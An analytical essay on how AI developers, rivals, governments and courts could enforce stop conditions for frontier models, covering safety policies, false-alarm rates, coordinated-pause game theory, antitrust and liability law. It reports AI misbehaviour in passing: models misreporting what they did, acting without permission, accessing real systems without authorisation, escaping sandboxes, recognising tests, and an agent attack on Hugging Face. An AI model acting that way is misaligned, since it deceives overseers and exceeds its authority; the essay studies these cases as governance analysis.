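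It is hard to let a developer correct its stop conditions without also letting it escape them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company does not have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. A safer policy would let stricter rules start immediately but make looser ones wait six months. A company that loosened a rule to release a model next month would then still have to obey the old one.

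### A threshold that Astra reached and passed through

Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

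In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

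On 1 September, two days before Astra's release began, OpenAI announced that the threshold had been met and that it judged its safeguards sufficient. The prospect of reaching the threshold had already delayed parts of Astra's development, but the threshold did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model once the company decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden cyber requests written to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences can still block requests that Astra doesn't refuse, so the remaining 8.5% is not a rate of successful attacks. But OpenAI gave no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether a score of 85% would have delayed the release.

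OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and sold the rest of the model, a compromise that a simple choice between stopping and continuing would have ruled out. This works when the danger comes from an ability that can be separated from the model's other abilities. Dishonesty is harder to remove before selling a model, because it can appear in any task.

### From what a model can do to what it does

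Developers' thresholds mostly concern capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three policies that combine tests of a model's full capabilities with conditions for halting when safeguards are inadequate.

It is sensible to base the first stop conditions on capability. A model that cannot design a weapon cannot help anyone build one, whatever its aims, while a capable model with no bad aims can still be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. If developers make a serious attempt to get a model's best performance on a capability test, a poor score is some evidence that the model lacks the capability. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims if the model may have recognised the test.

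A capability threshold does little about misbehaviour that people have already seen. A model below the threshold can lie and exceed its instructions without triggering the rule, and once a model has crossed it, new misbehaviour has no further effect. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as part of the normal course of business, so a company that needed the release more urgently could have decided differently.

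Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers those that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. These criteria concern what a model could do. Evidence about whether it tends to deceive or sabotage is considered later, as part of the argument that it is safe. A company could therefore see its model sabotage a small project and still conclude that the model had too little access to meet the threshold.

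A threshold on observed misbehaviour would have to be defined by acts that staff can recognise without knowing the model's aims. "An agent used a password nobody had given it" is a much better trigger than "the model is scheming", which people can dispute indefinitely. Developers would also need to settle four questions that they can often leave aside when they write a capability threshold.

One question for a stop condition is whether failed attempts count. Mowshowitz wants to count them even when a safeguard blocks the model or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Otherwise, a developer could strengthen the sandbox and record fewer incidents while the model's tendency to misbehave stayed the same.

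A developer must also decide whether the rule limits the number of incidents or their rate. Anthropic's six cases of unauthorised access amounted to about one in every 23,500 evaluation runs. A rule that allowed no such access would have stopped the evaluations at the first case, while one that tolerated a rate of one in 10,000 would have let them continue, even though the models had entered real systems. A single case should be enough to trigger a stop for serious acts. A rate makes more sense for common, minor faults, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

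The rule must also cover related models. If a fault came from training data or rewards, other models trained with them may share it, and a stop that covers only the version where someone found the fault would leave those models running.

Finally, the developer must decide how much good behaviour is enough to restart. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs and nobody fixes it, it still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 new runs without misbehaving. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. For an act as rare as Anthropic's six incidents, the developer would need about 70,000 clean runs. These figures assume the model behaves the same way in the new runs as in the old ones, which is less likely if it can recognise a test.

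Under such a rule, a developer that monitors less finds fewer incidents and so stops less often. The rule should therefore treat a gap in monitoring as a trigger too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a similar safeguard in OpenAI's Control Room system. Before a model in a research job can answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again, so staff cannot keep a model running by letting the safety system break. OpenAI introduced this mode first for its frontier research.

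OpenAI has also started to make a model's behaviour a condition for proceeding with it. For Astra, it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. This requirement is closer to a threshold on misbehaviour than OpenAI's Critical cyber level is, though staff can still fail to test for the fault that later matters.

### The price of false alarms

A strict trigger will sometimes stop safe work. Suppose a developer checks a training run once a week, and the check wrongly finds a problem 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false stop in a year is:

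1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

If each stop leaves thousands of processors idle for days, managers will have good reason to complain about the rule.

The developer could require a second check to confirm each alarm. If that check makes its errors independently and confirms only one false alarm in ten, the weekly chance of a false stop falls to 0.1%, and the yearly chance falls to about 5%. If the two checks share weaknesses and the second confirms half of all false alarms, the yearly chance is still about 23%.

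Requiring confirmation also means missing more real problems. Suppose the weekly check catches 90% of real problems, and the second check confirms 80% of those. Together they catch 72%, so the share missed rises from 10% to 28%.

Requiring confirmation means missing more real problems, which could be catastrophic, but it also makes each alarm more likely to be real. If a real problem is present in one week out of 200, only about 31% of alarms from the weekly check alone will be real, compared with about 78% of confirmed alarms. People who learn that most alarms are false may start ignoring them, and Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false. A somewhat less sensitive system could stop dangerous work more often if staff believed its alarms.

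A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by pausing immediately and using the confirming check to decide whether to resume. A false alarm then delays work only for as long as it takes to clear. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts comes close to this, but the activity continues while staff investigate. Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so for severe alerts OpenAI could pause first and investigate afterwards.

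Customers face a similar choice. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. Asking the user reduces needless interruptions, but the user wants the task finished and is a poor judge of whether the agent should have been doing it.

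### Making the developer argue for permission to continue

When people are unsure whether training is safe, an ordinary stop condition lets it continue until someone finds enough evidence against it. A developer that needs an approved safety case waits until someone has provided enough evidence that training is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for decisions about developing AI models as well as deploying them.

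OpenAI wrote in September that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each increase in capability may bring behaviour that engineers did not expect. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), describes how approval would work. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can block the run.

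Once training has started, the guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* adds that developers should set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would need other rules for using and selling models.

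OpenAI has since put parts of this into practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Control Room also requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that safety-case-based pacing would probably fail under pressure. He is writing mainly about proposals in which outside auditors review a safety case before deployment. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements. Because companies will also have strong incentives to continue, he thinks reviewers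 are likely to approve dangerous models, and the companies will be able to point to the approval. He also likens holding off until a dangerous deployment to braking only at the edge of a cliff.

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection about timing, because they apply before and during training. The objection about pressure applies to them more strongly, because the people with vetoes work for the company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all of them. The added vetoes would help most if their holders had different information and interests, since three executives who all want the same release may provide little more protection than one.

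The dissenting report is more promising than its minor role in the process suggests. A written objection stays on record even if the run goes ahead, whereas a veto helps only if somebody is willing to use it. If the objector proves right, the leaders who approved the run will have to explain why they were not persuaded. OpenAI plans to hold senior leaders responsible for safety cases in their performance reviews, which gives them some personal reason to take objections seriously, though the company would still decide the consequences for them.

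### Taking the decision out of the developer's hands

Developers currently make most decisions about their stop conditions internally. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's internal councils, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's board and trust as the bodies that review serious risks. A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly would have to give someone outside the company the power to enforce its stop conditions.

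A developer could bind itself quickly by contract, promising a large customer, a cloud provider or an insurer that it will stop under stated conditions and pay damages if it does not. But the other party can waive its rights, and a customer whose business depends on the model may prefer that the developer keep it running. An insurer that expects to pay for damage the model causes has a better reason to insist on a stop.

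A law is harder to escape than a voluntary commitment and can also bind rivals, which would address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. Current rules cover only part of what a stop condition needs. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the assessments it makes for these laws cover models deployed outside the company, but cover internal models only in some cases. Much of what OpenAI promises about training therefore remains voluntary.

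The developer could also give an outside body a veto. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Such a body needs enough expertise to understand the evidence and enough independence to reject it. The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

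Without a law or a willing regulator, a developer could still put money at stake. It could deposit a sum with an independent arbiter, publish the terms, and lose the money if it continued after the trigger. The forfeit has to be large enough to matter:

forfeit × chance that the arbiter proves a breach > gain from continuing

If ignoring a month-long stop would earn the developer $500 million, and the arbiter would prove the breach half the time, the forfeit must exceed $1 billion. With a smaller forfeit, the developer would still expect to profit from continuing. The arbiter also needs access to the developer's records, because a developer that can hide a breach has little to fear from even a very large forfeit.

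A stop rule can leave stopping to the developer and give outsiders control over restarting. The developer's own staff and monitors can stop a run within minutes, which outsiders would struggle to do. Restarting is less urgent, so an outside body has time to examine the repair. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes when training resumed in October 2026. If the restart had needed their approval, the models would have stayed off until they had verified the fixes.

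## Whether competitors can stop together

A developer that lets an outside body decide when it can restart still stops alone, and a less careful rival can use the time to overtake it. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that rivals stop together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. The developers would then study the danger, add precautions, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

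Alaga and Schuett described four ways competing developers could pause together. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed its tests, or obey a law that required them to pause. A shared auditor mainly lets each developer know whether the others have stopped. Whether that is enough depends on what a developer could gain by continuing alone. A law adds a penalty for continuing.

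### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers find that their newest models misbehave, and each must decide whether to stop or continue. The invented numbers below represent everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own survival.

| One developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival stops | Its payoff if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 1 |
| Continue | 8 | 3 |
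| Continue, with a penalty of 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Continue, when continuing alone is less attractive | 5 | 3 |

With no penalty, a developer gets 8 by continuing and 6 by stopping if its rival stops. If its rival continues, it gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Continuing is better in both cases, so it "dominates" stopping. Both developers therefore continue and get 3 each, although they would have gotten 6 each by stopping together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI race. Promises don't help, because even a developer that fully believed its rival's promise to stop would get more by continuing.

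A penalty of 3 for continuing reverses the result. Continuing now yields 5 if the rival stops and 0 if it doesn't, while stopping still yields 6 and 1. Stopping is therefore better whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if developers were certain to incur it. As with a forfeit held by an arbiter, the penalty must be larger if a developer might escape it. A penalty of 3 works only if inspectors catch more than two-thirds of violations.

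Now remove the penalty, and suppose both developers come to believe that continuing alone would endanger them too, so that it pays 5 instead of 8. A developer that expects its rival to stop prefers to stop, because 6 is more than 5. If it expects the rival to continue, it still prefers to continue, because 3 is more than 1. Both stopping is stable, but so is both continuing, and the developers need enough assurance to get from one to the other. If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping pays when:

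6q + 1(1 − q) > 5q + 3(1 − q), which gives q > 2/3

Each developer must be more than two-thirds confident that the other will stop. A small penalty of 1 lowers the required confidence to one-third, so modest fines can be enough in an agreement with good inspections.

The more developers there are, the harder it is for any one of them to be confident that the rest will stop. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, and one violation is enough to spoil the pause. The chance that all five stop is about 59%.

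Developers may also face the choice repeatedly. Return to the version in which continuing alone pays 8, and suppose each developer threatens to continue forever if the other breaks the agreement. A violator gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, while a developer that keeps the agreement gets 6 each time. If δ is the chance that another round follows, keeping the agreement pays when:

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 2/5

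So a 40% chance of another round could sustain a pause without any fine, provided each side can see what the other does. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, weakens the threat of retaliation in later rounds. A developer might expect one undisturbed round to give it a lead that nobody could close, so it would have no retaliation to fear.

### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 supply

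In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, they wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Mowshowitz points out, they wanted preparation for future coordination and did not ask companies to slow down yet.

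The letter therefore imposes no penalty and gives developers only a little assurance that their rivals would pause. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter that they included chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A developer has more reason to believe in a rival's pause if the rival's chief scientist has publicly asked for a way to slow down, but the signatories did not commit their employers to anything.

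On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align their models, not to halt training, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

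The evaluators would provide assurance. Limits on the rate of progress could work through penalties if governments enforce them, or through assurance if they don't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of all US frontier developers because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects legislation to be slow and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

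Political scientist David Karpf doubts that voluntary monitoring would work. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison with banking supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection is right if continuing alone has a payoff of 8, because a developer would then break the agreement even if it trusted its rivals. It is weaker if the leading developers believe that continuing alone would endanger them, since an evaluator's report could then give them the confidence to stop.

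Amodei's rivals replied quickly. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea. These replies are weak evidence that the developers would stop, since a developer that planned to continue would gain by encouraging the others to stop.

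According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it. Such an agreement would also let each developer keep building its lead during the pause.

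On 30 November, Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Such a law could set the penalty that his September plan did not specify.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is better evidence of its intentions than an endorsement, because the company could lose part of its lead. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. If OpenAI delayed a comparable training run in response, that would suggest that assurance can work between the two companies.

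Both games assume that developers would rather all stop than all continue. Amodei may not agree, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Assurance or penalties might make a pause feasible, but neither would persuade a developer that thinks a joint pause is worse than all continuing.

He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. A pause that everyone joined would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties would be desirable. The answer would show whether the obstacle to a pause is fear of rivals or a preference for continuing. Anthropic had called in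 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, but it could want that ability without wanting to use it yet.

Two other proposals would have governments enforce the slowdown. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommended scenario, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance AI could bring need to avoid its risks first. If he is right, even someone who cares mainly about prosperity should prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.

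The other proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep using current, safe AI applications.

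Under either plan, a government could punish companies on its own territory but could not fine another superpower. The agreement between the two governments would depend mostly on assurance and on each side's threat to resume if the other cheated.

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is much more modest. It includes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. A hotline imposes no limits or penalties on either country, but it could help the two governments form a common view of an accident, which they would need before negotiating any limit.

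### What inspectors could see

A developer that promises to stop could secretly keep working. Inspectors would need to watch its chips, its training runs and its research, some of which are much easier to hide than others.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. A frontier training run needs a very large number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and later check that they are still where their owners said they would be. They might miss smuggled chips or chips bought before the counting began.

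Even a perfect count would not show what the chips are used for. The same processors can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of how a developer used them, or access to the data centre. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from customer use, because a model being trained this way also spends much of its time producing answers. A developer could also split a forbidden training run into smaller runs at several sites.

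Research is much easier to hide, since a few people can develop a better training method with little equipment. Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If they doubled what each unit of computing could achieve every year, for example, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would match one eight times larger at the start. The agreement would have to lower the limit over time or restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues propose restricting both computing power and research, and they make verification central because the parties do not trust one another.

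AI research by AI systems may be easier to detect than research by people. A company that uses thousands of agents to design its next model needs chips to run them, so inspectors who can track computing power have some chance of detecting the work. This matters because automated research is the kind of research the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" most want to be able to slow.

Critics of any joint pause can still argue that the most determined developers will continue in secret while honest ones fall behind. Supporters can answer that inspections don't have to catch everything, because forcing a cheat to work with a few hidden chips reduces what it gains. In the two-developer game, inspections that cut the payoff for continuing alone from 8 to 5 would make assurance sufficient. This reply would fail if computing power became less important and a small team could make a decisive advance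 with only a few chips.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to resist inspection, because verifying a training run may reveal valuable secrets. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Two rival governments would have even more to protect, especially if they used the same data centres for military work.

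### Why American law may forbid a joint pause

For American developers, an agreement to slow down together might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts assess such agreements in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output can also be illegal per se. For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. A court could see a promise by rival companies to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output. If it did, Holland & Knight think the court would be unlikely to accept a safety justification.

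The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court did not accept that the supposed dangers of competition could justify the ban.

Developers would be on safer legal ground if they shared safety research and then set their schedules independently. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, but a pause is an agreement to do less. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may also deter more modest cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing, even when it would clearly be beneficial.

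Amodei suggests that the government could mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules. Congress could also pass a safe harbour, a law that protects specified kinds of cooperation. A regulator could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because companies obeying a rule would not need an agreement with their rivals.

The waiver has met strong opposition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow but reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. As its headline indicates, the Trump administration accused them of trying to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and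 Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

These critics have good reason to be suspicious. A cartel profits by limiting production and charging higher prices. Leading developers that agreed to stop training new models but kept selling their current ones would be in a similar position, even if their concern about safety were sincere. They would have less need to spend money on the next generation and less fear that a rival would overtake them.

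Supporters can reply by designing the pause so that companies gain less from it. A waiver could cover only named safety measures, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, require a government official to attend, and expire after a year. The limits could apply only to the most capable models, which would leave most new companies free to grow. Regulation would need no waiver, and developers that wanted safety more than protection from competition should be willing to accept regulation instead. The American Conservative argues that regulation would also help established companies, because newcomers would find it harder to afford compliance. Applying the limits only to the most capable models would answer much of that objection, though a newcomer that caught up would still face them.

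The US government has shown that it can slow several developers without an agreement between them. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both decisions concerned what the models could do, so the government would need a different basis for acting on misbehaviour.

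### Countries outside the agreement

A pause that binds every American developer could still benefit China. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear this, and that Chinese developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. For a government that fears this, stopping alone is the outcome with a payoff of 1.

Amodei supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protecting models better against theft, so that China is less able to catch up during a pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down.

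In the game, a lead makes it easier for a country to stop. Take the version where continuing alone has a payoff of 5, and suppose a lead raises the payoff for stopping alone from 1 to 2. The country then needs to be only one-half confident that its rival will stop, down from two-thirds. If the payoff for stopping alone rose above 3, the country would do better to stop whatever its rival did. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies slowed down.

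But a lead allows only a pause shorter than the lead itself. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and if the United States were nine months ahead, it would fall behind by stopping for that long. His approach may also make a longer agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chinese officials have less reason to trust a pause whose main advocate also wants to restrict their supply of chips.

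A short pause among democracies and a long agreement with China therefore call for somewhat different policies. Export controls help with the short pause. China would need to gain something by joining the long agreement, perhaps access to chips in exchange for inspections of how it uses them.

### When an incident makes agreement easier

Developers and governments are more likely to agree to stop if they have all seen the same dangerous event. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had to rely on one company's private assessment of its own model. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers with no special access to the companies called the recent incidents a warning shot and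 used them to argue for protection.

A shared incident helps because all the developers revise their estimates together, and each knows that the others have done so. If only one changes its mind, the pause can still fail. Suppose developer A has good evidence of a danger and now values continuing alone at 5, while developer B still values it at 8. B will continue whatever A does. A knows this, so it continues too, because it gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping.

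A developer that suspects a hidden danger often has trouble convincing its competitors. Developer A might find signs of scheming in its own model's internal activity, but competitor B cannot easily check them, and A may not want to reveal how its model works. B may also suspect that A is exaggerating because it has fallen behind and wants everyone to slow down. Even if B believes A, B can tell itself that its own models are different.

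A visible incident can also make agreement harder. An attack shows how powerful a system is as well as how dangerous, and a government may conclude that it needs such a system before its enemies get one. In the terms of the game, the incident would then increase the payoff for continuing alone. The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, quoted in Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

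Rivals may also blame an incident on one company's carelessness. OpenAI's weak isolation contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and a competitor could have responded by improving its own sandbox and carrying on. Anthropic's discovery of similar incidents made that response harder to defend. A quick fix can also lead developers to carry on, because they have less reason to give anything up if they believe the problem is solved.

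Plan A relies on repeated shocks to bring governments to an agreement. Alexander describes several "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model that found long-hidden security flaws, which convince Washington that it is losing control. In response to the real events of 2026, leading developers publicly agreed that they should slow down, but according to Alberto, Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The hotline with China followed later in September, so the two governments were willing to exchange information about accidents before either would accept a limit on development.

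When a danger is hidden, developers could agree on the test for it before anyone knows whose model will fail. Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor has this advantage. If company A's model failed, company B would already have promised to stop, and it would hear of the failure from an auditor that had examined both companies' models by the same method. B might still break its promise, but it could much less easily claim that A had invented the danger.

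## What courts and regulators can force

The law applies to a developer whether or not it joins an agreement with its rivals. A court can make the developer pay for harm it causes or order it to change its conduct. A regulator may also be able to demand its records, examine its models or take its products off the market. Judges and officials need evidence to do any of this, so their powers are easier to use in the open scenario than in the hidden one.

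### Four legal routes

Tort law lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused it. They most often allege negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose monitoring a set of evaluations would cost $2 million, and without it there is a 1% chance that agents do $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, so a reasonable developer would pay for the monitoring.

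Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Weil argues that developing frontier AI is one of these activities. A developer could reply that AI is now an everyday product, though very few companies train frontier models.

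Strict liability also covers defective products, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. Two of Florida's ten claims against OpenAI are for product liability (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). In 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)).

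A public nuisance is conduct that harms or threatens a whole community or a large number of people. Governments usually bring public nuisance claims, and they can do so before a disaster happens. They usually ask a judge to order an end to the nuisance.

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, to punish and deter. American courts generally reserve them for malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety.

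### Why it matters what a developer knew

Negligence depends on the dangers a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example reasonably estimated the chance of an accident at one in 10,000. The expected harm would be $50,000, and a court would not expect the developer to spend $2 million on monitoring. If staff later see agents leaving their test environment and raise their estimate to 1%, omitting the monitoring becomes negligent, even though the model has not changed.

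In an open scenario, an injured person can show the court the alert or message from which staff learned of the danger. In a hidden scenario, they must prove that the developer should have found a danger its tests did not reveal. If the model deceived competent testers, the developer may have a good defence.

Proof that a company knew of a danger also helps plaintiffs with the other claims. A company must know of a danger to consciously disregard it, so warnings that staff saw and overrode are the natural evidence for punitive damages. In 2017, a California appeals court held lead paint manufacturers liable for public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

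Several plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that it knew of the dangers. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company and Sam Altman pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued over the attack on Hugging Face on 29 September 2026. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

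But knowing about a danger doesn't create a legal duty to act on it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees reviewed the killer's account months before the shooting, saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. It replies that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying them, and that it had no legal duty to notify them because it is not a licensed psychotherapist. The danger came from a person, not a misaligned AI, but a company could also keep a warning about a misaligned model to itself. If a court found that the company owed outsiders no duty, proof that staff had seen the danger would not be enough to hold it liable.

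Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but courts usually apply it only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954, Washington's supreme court refused to make a company pay when the noise of its blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young. A developer could argue that a strange accident lay outside the dangers that justify strict liability for AI.

### The incentive not to look

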